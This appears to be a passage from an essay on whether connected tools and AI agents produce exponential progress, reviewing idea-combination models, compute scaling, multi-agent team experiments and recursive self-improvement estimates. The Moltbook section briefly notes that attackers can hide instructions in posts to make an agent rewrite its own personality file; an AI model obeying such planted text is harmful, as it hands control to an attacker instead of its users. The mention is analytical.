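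Matt Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the argument with a simple example. A society starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and 1% of the pairs turn out to be viable. After testing them all, it has 149 ideas and 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 60 more ideas. The number of untested pairs reaches 1.6 million in the sixth round and 153 million in the seventh. If testing a pair costs a million dollars, the entire 2020 output of the United States would have paid for 21 million tests. The society can therefore test every pair in the early rounds, when growth accelerates, but only a fraction of them from the seventh round on. Growth then depends on how much it spends on testing. If a constant share of tests succeeds and each success brings in income for more tests, growth is exponential.

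That share might not stay constant. Clancy explains that in Weitzman's model, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine and can become infinite if they become easier to combine. If they become harder, a thin tail in the distribution of productivity slows growth further. When productivity follows a normal distribution, a society with a current best of 0 needs two tests on average to find something better. With a current best of 1 it needs about six, and with a current best of 5, more than three million. If the testing budget grows exponentially, K does too, but ln K grows only linearly, so the percentage rate of progress falls every year.

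Jones avoids this slowdown by assuming that inventors can dismiss most bad recipes with almost no effort. A cook can reject chicken ice cream without making it, and chess grandmasters find good moves without considering every line of play. In his model, the number of recipes that improve on the record grows only about as fast as the number of researchers, so the work that takes substantial effort remains manageable. The assumption is reasonable for obviously bad combinations but less convincing for a drug or an alloy that looks promising and then fails in the laboratory.

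Patent records suggest that most inventions combine existing technologies, as the argument about interacting tools requires. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) analyzed the codes that the US patent office assigns to the technologies behind each invention's novelty. Of all patents granted from 1790 to 2010, 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. New codes have become much rarer since about 1870, while new combinations have kept appearing.

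But for almost two centuries, the number of combinations in use has grown only in proportion to the number of patents, with about 60 new combinations for every 100 patents. The other 40 patents reuse an earlier combination. At that ratio, eight million patents contain about five million combinations, while the roughly 161,000 existing codes could form 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion groups of three. Youn and colleagues found that the gap between possible and actual combinations has widened over time, and that inventors reuse combinations far more often than if they chose at random. About half of recent patents with several codes take all of them from a single broad class of technology.

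This is what one would expect if inventors' effort sets the pace, as Weitzman thought. But the codes don't show how valuable a patent is, so a few of the rare combinations may matter more than millions of ordinary ones.

### Whether AI can do the searching

If the scarce resource is the capacity to test ideas, AI might supply more of it. Software can generate and check ideas day and night, on as many computers as someone will pay for.

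Clancy describes a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl in which researchers become less able to search the possible combinations as their number grows, so progress slows but never stops. They expect AI to speed up invention for a time, but doubt that it can remove this limit in the long run, because any searcher will eventually face too many combinations. Just 266 ideas have about as many subsets as there are atoms in the observable universe. The US patent office has more than 150,000 detailed technology categories, and the number of possible subsets of them has more than 45,000 digits. However many combinations there are, AI can still help by finding existing knowledge for researchers to adapt.

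Numbers of this size don't settle the question, because a good search method tries only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The independent writer Gwern Branwen gives several examples in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. One is the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, for which the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. By 2007, they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Other programs, called SAT solvers, look for a set of true and false values that meets a long list of conditions. They can handle planning problems with more than a million variables and 100 million conditions, and programmers now use them routinely in computer security and theorem proving. Chess and Go programs also search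 enormous numbers of possible continuations, and they beat every human player.

In each of these successes, a computer could check a candidate quickly, by adding up distances or applying the rules of a game, and the problem's structure showed where to look next. Swapping two neighbouring cities changes a route's length only slightly, so a program can improve a good route gradually. Thomas Edison, by contrast, tried thousands of materials before he found a suitable light bulb filament, and he had to build a bulb for each trial. AI can reduce the number of such trials by predicting which ones will fail, but the remaining trials still take laboratory time. Automated search therefore helps most where testing can also be automated, as in much of software and mathematics. Its effect on other kinds of invention depends on how good the predictions are.

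### When the parts depend on one another

Even a cheap test is of little help if almost every change makes something else worse. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a model of this problem. A technology has n components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects d components, namely itself and d − 1 others. Each attempt at improvement goes as follows:

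1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for all the d components that it affects.
3. Keep the change if the total cost of those components falls, and otherwise undo it.

Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the starting cost, and earlier improvements have cut every component to 10% of its starting cost. If d = 1, one attempt in ten succeeds. If d = 2, one in 50 does, because the total of two random draws must be low. If d = 3, about one in 220 does, and if d = 10, about one in 3.6 million.

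Over many attempts t, the total cost falls in proportion to

t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, halving the cost of a technology takes twice as many attempts if d = 1, eight times as many if d = 3, and 1,024 times as many if d = 10. The case d = 3 means that costs fall by about 20% each time the number of attempts doubles, which is close to a figure often reported for real industries when cumulative production stands in for attempts.

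A large technology can improve as fast as a small one in the long run if its parts have equally few links, because the number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent. When some components have more links than others, the component that is hardest to improve comes to account for most of the cost, and progress comes in rare jumps when someone improves it. The connections that create new combinations can therefore also slow improvement. McNerney and colleagues suggest reducing the links between components, which is the idea behind modular design. They also acknowledge that the inventors in their model change things at random, whereas real engineers use science and experience, so improvement is probably easier than the model implies.

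Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested the prediction on 27 technologies, whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. To estimate how strongly the parts of each technology interact, they counted six words, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", in its 100 most-cited patents. Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so this measure of interaction accounts for about 31% of the differences. A word count is a crude measure, and much of the rest may come from other causes, but the relationship is in the direction the model predicts.

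Physics helps explain why some technologies are more modular than others. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power, such as engines. Chips process information at very low power, and their designers can isolate the parts electrically so that one hardly disturbs another. In an engine, the parts must match one another to transfer power efficiently, and heat and vibration spread among them. To limit weight, designers also tend to give one part several jobs. Software tools exchange information, so in this respect they are more like chips.

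File conversion shows what modular design can achieve. If ten file formats share a common intermediate format, ten programs that read files into it and ten that write files from it are enough for all 90 conversions. An eleventh format needs only two more programs and adds 20 new conversions. The number of pairs is a good measure of capability here because the parts fit together and nearly every pair is useful. But the number of pairs grows only as the square of the number of formats. The number of longer chains grows exponentially, but they add no new capability, because converting a file from A to B and then to C gives the same result as converting it directly from A to C.

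### Exponential hardware, linear results

Computing power is a case in which an input really did grow exponentially for decades. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured what it brought in five fields. Economists usually assume that output follows a power of the input, in which case exponential growth in one produces exponential growth in the other. They found instead that each tenfold increase in computing power added a roughly constant amount to performance:

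| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather | three-day forecasts better by a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

Computing power accounted for between 49% and 94% of the differences in performance in these fields. Chess programs used about 100 million times as much computing power in 2019 as in 1957. Chess also shows where the logarithm comes from. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means evaluating a million. Each extra move multiplies the number of positions by ten.

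The chess and Go results are linear only on the logarithmic Elo scale, where a gain of 242 points means about four times the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Changing the scale makes no such difference in the other three fields. A forecast can't be better than perfectly accurate, and BP's success rate can't rise by 43 points three times. The gains also come from both computing power and other improvements over the same years, such as better algorithms, which can raise performance on the same hardware. But if computers stopped getting cheaper and algorithms stopped improving, each further gain of the same size would cost ten times as much as the last.

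Branwen argues that diminishing returns do not make AI unimportant, because a small gain in ability can have large effects, especially in competition. He was replying to the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that designing greater intelligence becomes harder so quickly that a runaway increase is unlikely. A runner wins a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes gains a great deal if its profit margin is only a few per cent. Small advantages also accumulate. In Branwen's example from 2016, the best chess program had an expected score of 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which would mean winning 99.8% of five-game matches if there were no draws. By 2021, the gap between the best program and Carlsen's peak had grown from 476 Elo points to 665, according to Thompson and colleagues.

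His most striking example is the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. He thinks that each added neuron probably added less capability than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, changed the whole planet. Software has the further advantage that people can copy it. A person needs many years of training to become a world-class Go player, but a trained program can run on another computer as soon as someone installs it.

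These examples show that small gains in performance can have large consequences. They are weaker evidence that capability grows exponentially, because many of the large effects come from being ahead of someone else. If every shipping company buys the same route-planning software, none gains an advantage over the others, and the only benefit left is the 1% or 2% that the software saves.

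## What happens when AI agents and tools are connected

AI agents are probably the best case for the claim that connected tools multiply one another's power. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and reacts to the results. Agents are as easy to copy as any other software, and they can communicate in ordinary language, so one can usually read what another produces. Two or more agents that divide work or exchange messages form a multi-agent system. Researchers can run the same task with one agent, ten or a thousand and measure the difference, which nobody can do with the history of technology.

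### The case for a society of agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next intelligence explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They compare the growth of this society's intelligence to the growth of a city, and reject the idea that the singularity will be a single giant mind that keeps improving itself.

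They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Language let people build on what others had discovered, and writing, law and bureaucracy let them coordinate for longer than anyone's working life. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand how the accounts served the whole economy. Agents could go further than people, because an agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy a different subtask and combine the results. The copies can do the same with their own subtasks.

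The other part concerns reasoning inside a single AI model. Evans and his co-authors report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through problems in a way that resembles a debate among several viewpoints, and that encouraging this debate makes the models more accurate. The behaviour emerged in models whose training rewarded only correct answers. These findings are good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weaker evidence for connecting separate agents, which have to summarise what they know in messages. Within a single model, everything written so far is available to every viewpoint.

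Neither argument gives a growth rate. Evans and colleagues do not think intelligence is a single quantity, so it is unclear what a curve of its growth would measure. Their history is consistent with exponential, hyperbolic or much slower growth in the power of a society of agents.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might go from human-level ability to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. Their four routes are larger models, new kinds of algorithm, recursive self-improvement and collectives of agents. They point out that human organisations need many layers of management partly because people can exchange only so much information, while an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. Agents can also be coordinated by markets, through prices and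 auctions, and they cite work by Qi, Tomašev and others on such agent economies. They say that a collective's capability might grow in proportion to its size, complexity and speed, or faster, and leave open which.

Genewein and colleagues also separate two processes. In the first, someone enlarges a collective once, on a fixed budget, and friction between the agents grows with its size. In the second, agents specialise, do the same work with fewer resources, and put the savings into more agents, which makes further specialisation possible. Only the second process reinforces itself. If the savings let a collective grow by 10% every round, it is about 117 times as large after 50 rounds. If growth starts at 10% but halves each round, the collective never grows by more than about 21% in total. They note that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, since most are copies of one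 general model with different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel.

The engineer Eric Drexler anticipated much of this in 2019 with his account of comprehensive AI services, in which many specialised systems provide broad capability without needing a single all-purpose agent. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the possibility of a powerful collective emerging from a market in AI services without anyone designing it.

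### A controlled test

Comparing one agent with a team is only fair if both have the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept the instructions, tools and total computation the same and changed only the model and the way the agents were organised. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. There were five arrangements:

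- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent assigns the work, checks it and combines the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent assigns the work, and the others can also exchange messages.

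The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and how much better or worse the best and worst teams did relative to that rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
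| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Over all benchmarks and arrangements, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, or practically nothing.

Financial analysis divides easily into separate parts. One agent can read news about regulation, another company filings, and a third can study a merger's effect on operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and runs out of steps before it has looked at everything. The Minecraft tasks are short chains in which each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall. In the centralised team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory they could all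 already see, and a third did the crafting. The first two used part of the budget without contributing anything.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression changes sign at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. On the software repair and command-line benchmarks, the rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

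A team understandably has less to add when one agent already does well, since a success rate of 62.9% cannot rise by more than 59% in relative terms. But the precise threshold is doubtful, because the first coefficient, 0.040, is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the second is only suggestive after a correction for testing many coefficients at once. A low success rate also doesn't guarantee a benefit, since centralised teams did much worse than single agents on the command-line tasks.

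### What the coordination costs

Coordination overhead is the extra messages and computation that a multi-agent system needs compared with one agent. Kim and colleagues measured it mainly by counting turns, the steps in which an agent reasons and responds.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | 0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
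| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The decentralised teams took more than three and a half times as many turns as a single agent and gained about one percentage point. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so a team of ten would need about 157 turns. Under a fixed budget, that would leave each agent very little computation for its own reasoning, and they conclude that teams run into a hard limit at three or four agents. However, in their own tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's weaker models, did best with seven.

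They also report a trade-off between tools and coordination. An agent needs part of its budget to work out which tool to call and how, and a team divides the budget among its members, so teams should struggle most when there are many tools. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Teams did about as well as single agents on the office benchmark, which had the most tools (16), and far worse in Minecraft, which had four. The relevant coefficient even seems to have the opposite sign, because it links more tools to worse results for more efficient arrangements, and the single agent is the most efficient. With only six benchmarks, it is also hard to separate the effect of the number of tools from other differences between the tasks.

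Errors can also spread between agents. The study measured this in two ways. The first used records of what the agents did to estimate how much extra work resulted from coordination failures. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The second compared how often teams and single agents failed to complete the task, and gave a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time on average and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The larger figures do not mean that a team gives seventeen times as many wrong answers, since a failure rate of 53.4% cannot rise seventeenfold. Centralised teams did better than independent ones on both measures, probably because a lead agent can reject a bad result before it reaches the final answer.

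The study's full statistical model predicted which arrangement would suit a task much better than it predicted how well any arrangement would perform. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler model that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measurements of coordination added very little.

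Two features of the study limit what it can show about AI in late 2026. Its best models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Its computing budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per task, or 1,200 per agent in a team of four. An organisation with plenty of computing power may not care whether a team is efficient, as long as the team achieves more than one agent can.

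### Larger teams with larger budgets

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, removed the fixed budget. Each agent had up to six hours, so a larger team also had much more computation. The agents had to rebuild a large program from scratch without Internet access, and were scored on the share of tests that the new version passed. With no lead agent, each agent received the same instructions, chose a subtask, announced it to the others, and added its work to a shared store after testing it. The researchers used GPT-5.6-sol on the five hardest programs in the benchmark, and tried 1,024 agents on one of these, the document converter pandoc.

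| Agents | Possible pairs | Average score on five programs | Score on pandoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 28 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 496 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 8,128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | – | 55.1% |

Adding agents raised the score every time, which contradicts the idea of a hard limit at three or four. But the gains were far from exponential. Going from 128 agents to 1,024 multiplied the number of possible pairs by 64 and added about four percentage points to the score. The number of possible groups that can be formed from 1,024 agents has 309 digits, but the team scored only 1.6 times as high as a single agent. The remaining tests may be harder than those a single agent passes, so the percentages could understate the improvement. Even so, the number of agents had to grow exponentially to produce gains that were linear at best, much as Thompson and colleagues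 found for computing power in chess and weather forecasting.

The larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests after half an hour, 32 agents after an hour, and eight after an hour and a half. A single agent had still not reached 30% after two hours.

Toby Ord also sees speed as the main benefit of what he calls swarms. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes Ord's estimate that multiplying the number of agents by ten has the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. In one of Ord's examples, a swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member used about half as many as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. At Ord's estimated rate, 1,000 times as many agents would be worth only 27 to 125 times as many tokens. Clark nevertheless considers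 this efficient enough to make an intelligence explosion more likely.

If time doesn't matter, having one agent keep revising its work may be the better use of tokens. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares repeatedly refining a solution with generating many solutions in parallel on competitive programming problems. Refinement scored higher at every budget, for example about 0.49 against 0.45 with 160,000 tokens. Combining the two scored highest.

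There is also a limit to how much time a team can save. If a share p of a task can be divided among n workers and the rest must happen in sequence, the task speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/n)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists devised for parallel processors. With p = 95%, 20 workers are about 10 times as fast as one, 100 are about 17 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast. The law leaves out the time spent on coordination, so real teams should do worse. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) applies the law to AI agents and finds, as expected, the largest gains on tasks whose parts do not depend on one another.

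### Whether interaction adds anything

The experiments with bigger budgets don't show why larger teams do better. A hundred agents make a hundred attempts, and the best attempt is likely to be good even if the agents never communicate. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of communication from the effect of making more attempts. They gave 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and formalising a mathematical proof, to a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B. Each agent worked for 12 hours, either alone or in a team whose members could post notes for each other on a shared forum. A program scored every attempt.

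When the agents work alone, only the best result counts, as with Jones's recipes. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is approximately

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

for large N. The second term grows very slowly.

Sharing notes raises the average score. On a task of classifying the points in a network, one agent scored 52.1 on average, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. Both groups of ten had the same amount of time, so the extra 9.9 points must come from what the agents told one another. Teams of ten also beat the best of ten separate agents on seven of the other 11 tasks. This is the clearest evidence here that connecting agents achieves more than running them separately.

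The benefit did not keep growing with team size. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the result from one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Wang and colleagues offer one explanation from earlier research on groups of people and of models, which is that members of a large group converge on one solution and stop exploring others.

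So their best arrangement on most tasks cut most of the possible connections between agents. A team of 100 has 4,950 pairs that can exchange notes, while ten teams of ten have only 450. This counts against any theory that measures a system's potential by counting its links. The contrast with the team of 1,024 that rebuilt pandoc is probably due to the kind of work. A large program has thousands of parts for different agents to write, but 100 agents trying to speed up the same piece of code soon have the same ideas.

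Stronger models may not need teams for the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues switched to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that were easy for the model, but still helped clearly on hard ones. This fits the pattern behind the 45% threshold. If it holds in general, teams will remain useful as models improve, but for increasingly hard tasks. Teams can also make up for a weaker model. At the same price, teams of the small Qwen model beat five separate agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol on four of eight tasks.

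*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a far larger group, setting about 10,000 agents to work on a longstanding mathematical problem. Proofs suit large groups of agents because one success is enough and a computer may be able to check it. But a single run cannot show how the chance of success depends on the number of agents, since nobody knows how 1,000 would have done.

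### How the bill grows

Agents use many tokens to read one another's messages. If each of n agents reads what all the others wrote, there are n(n − 1) readings per round, or 90 for ten agents and 870 for 30. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull as a group, compares debating agents with agents that only correct their own work. It divides the tokens a group reads by its "effective" number of agents, to allow for duplicated effort. With 30 agents, debate used between 10 and 46 times as many tokens per effective agent as self-correction, depending on the task.

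In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the most efficient team size. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*, known for the warning that adding people to a late project makes it later. They had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose.

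A single agent used the fewest tokens in total, and the total kept rising up to 32 agents. The average per agent fell at first because the total grew more slowly than the team. Beyond about eight agents, the total grew faster than the team, which suggests that coordination was taking up a growing share of the work. The low average at eight agents doesn't show that eight is the best number, because it doesn't measure how good the applications were. Wu and colleagues propose a fixed structure with specialised roles and a coordinator. In their tests, it used about as many tokens as existing systems and produced work of similar quality, but took longer.

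Other findings suggest that such fixed structures may not be the best approach. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, teams performed worse when a manager was appointed to assign the work. Zhan and colleagues' agents all had the same instructions, but reviewers with particular expertise emerged in teams of 128, and several agents in the team of 1,024 began merging other agents' work. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected that people would need to design organisations of agents as carefully as they design companies. He now thinks he was wrong, because the models have learned to organise the work themselves.

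Coordination may therefore take less work as models improve, and the percentages that Kim and colleagues measured on 2025 models could change. But even well-organised agents must do some steps in sequence and read something about what the others are doing. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms will dramatically increase capability, and the gains measured so far from adding agents support his view.

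### Long chains of steps

Connecting tools in a sequence raises a different problem, because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
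|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A chain of steps that is ten times as long needs an error rate per step about ten times lower to be equally reliable. Adding tools to a workflow may increase the number of things it can do, but it produces a particular result only if every step required for that result works.

Ord has argued that AI agents behave much like this. In his model, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, according to the forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility*.

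Success becomes much more likely if a person or a program catches the mistakes. In the job with 100 steps, each block of ten steps succeeds 90.4% of the time. If the work is tested after every block and the agent repeats a failed block once, the chance that a block fails both times is less than 1%, and the chance that all ten blocks succeed rises from 37% to 91%. This takes about 10% more work, plus the tests. Testing only at the end is much less effective. Repeating the entire job once after a failure gives a success rate of 60% and takes 63% more work on average.

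Using several agents is another way to repeat an attempt. If agent i succeeds with probability pᵢ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

as *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) shows. The order makes no difference to this chance, but trying the agents one at a time and stopping at the first success saves money. The cheapest order starts with the agent that has the lowest cost per unit of success probability. Ten attempts at the job that succeeds 37% of the time would produce at least one success 99% of the time.

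Both calculations depend on a reliable test. Without one, the user has ten answers and no way to tell which are right. The calculations also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. If a model always misreads a certain instruction, all ten copies will misread it, and a checker based on that model may well approve the result.

Agents do catch some of one another's mistakes. In one software project run by Zhan and colleagues, several agents had approved a change before another found a case in which it failed. They withdrew their approval, the change's author fixed the problem, and the others reviewed it again. Kim and colleagues found that teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. If the 22.7% reduction applied to the chain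 of 100 steps, the error rate per step would fall from 1% to about 0.77%, and the success rate would rise moderately, from 37% to 46%.

Long chains therefore work best where errors show up early and are easy to correct. Programmers, for example, can run tests after every change. In a business negotiation or a medical trial, a mistake may not show up until months later, after most of the steps that depend on it are done.

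### Moltbook

The best-known attempt to connect large numbers of agents outside the laboratory is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Evans and colleagues call it one of the "embryonic glimpses" of a future in which billions of human and artificial minds interact. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that stores an agent's personality and memory in text files and activates it on a schedule.

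*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) covers the site's first twelve days, in which it collected 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. Lewis, a philosopher, asked whether agents could observe their own situation, draw conclusions from it and use them to change how they operate. The study presents three agents that did so. Some agents also adapted a method from scholars of Islam, who traditionally judge a saying of the Prophet by the chain of people who passed it on. The agents used it to decide which downloaded skills to trust and whether their own stored memories were authentic.

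It is hard to say how much of Moltbook's content the agents produced on their own. People could pose as agents or tell their agents what to post, so a strange or impressive message was not necessarily an agent's idea. For the three agents in the study, Lewis found signs of machine operation that rule out a human author. That result doesn't extend to the other accounts, and counting posts can't establish how many followed a person's instructions. Even an agent that posts without supervision is partly a human product, because somebody installed it, chose its model and could edit the file that describes its personality.

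Heavy traffic is also poor evidence of growing capability. The site had about six comments per post, but agents can exchange many comments without getting better at anything. The openness that lets an agent pick up useful methods also exposes it to hostile instructions, and an attacker who hides these in a text may get the agent to rewrite its own personality file. To find out whether the connections made the agents more capable, someone would have to give similar agents the same tasks with and without access to the site, as Wang and colleagues did with their much smaller forum.

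## When AI tools improve the making of AI

Good's argument depends on tools that improve toolmaking itself. For AI, this means a loop in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does more research. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. The agents that rebuilt pandoc are not an example of it, because they did not make the next team of agents any better.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that people use the term in very different ways. Some count any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that it has not reached that point. In the loosest sense, the feedback loop has been running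 for decades, because engineers use computers to design better computers. METR therefore prefers to ask how strong the feedback is.

### A threshold for acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains a simple model of the loop, which assumes that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of computers stays fixed. Progress then has to come from software, which here includes training methods, data and the programs that let an AI use tools. A loop that needs only software could run much faster than one that depends on building new chip factories.

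Full automation would first cause a jump in the number of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate its size. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person up to eight hours. That makes the daily output equivalent to the work of 20 million AI researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought guesses that such a workforce might double the efficiency of AI software every month or two, compared with about every six months before automation.

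A large workforce makes progress faster, but whether progress keeps getting faster depends on how quickly the research becomes harder. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the intervals shrink by a quarter each time. Infinitely many doublings would then take eight months in total, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment.

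The returns to research, r, generalise this example. They are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. One doubling of software therefore multiplies cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Since there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

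At r = 1 the factor is 1, and growth is exponential. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8 it takes 19% more. Forethought's example, in which each doubling takes 35% longer at r = 0.7, fits the formula. In the family dA/dt = kA^p, the exponent is p = 2 − 1/r, so any r above 1 makes p greater than 1 and growth hyperbolic.

The table shows what the formula gives if software starts at 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

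| r | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Software after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% longer | 7 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 21 | 114 |
| 1 | the same | 64 | 4,096 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 589 | no value (infinite at 9.2 months) |
| 2 | 29% shorter | no value (infinite at 3.4 months) | no value |

Whether r exceeds 1 determines whether the formula has a singularity, but it matters less for the first few doublings. Software becomes about a thousand times as efficient after just over six months at r = 1.2, after ten months at r = 1, and after about two years at r = 0.8. Even a loop that is slowing down could therefore bring great changes if it started fast enough.

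### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so all estimates of r come from research by people. The basic method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought applies it to computer algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. This is a very rough estimate, since few of those programmers were trying to improve algorithms.

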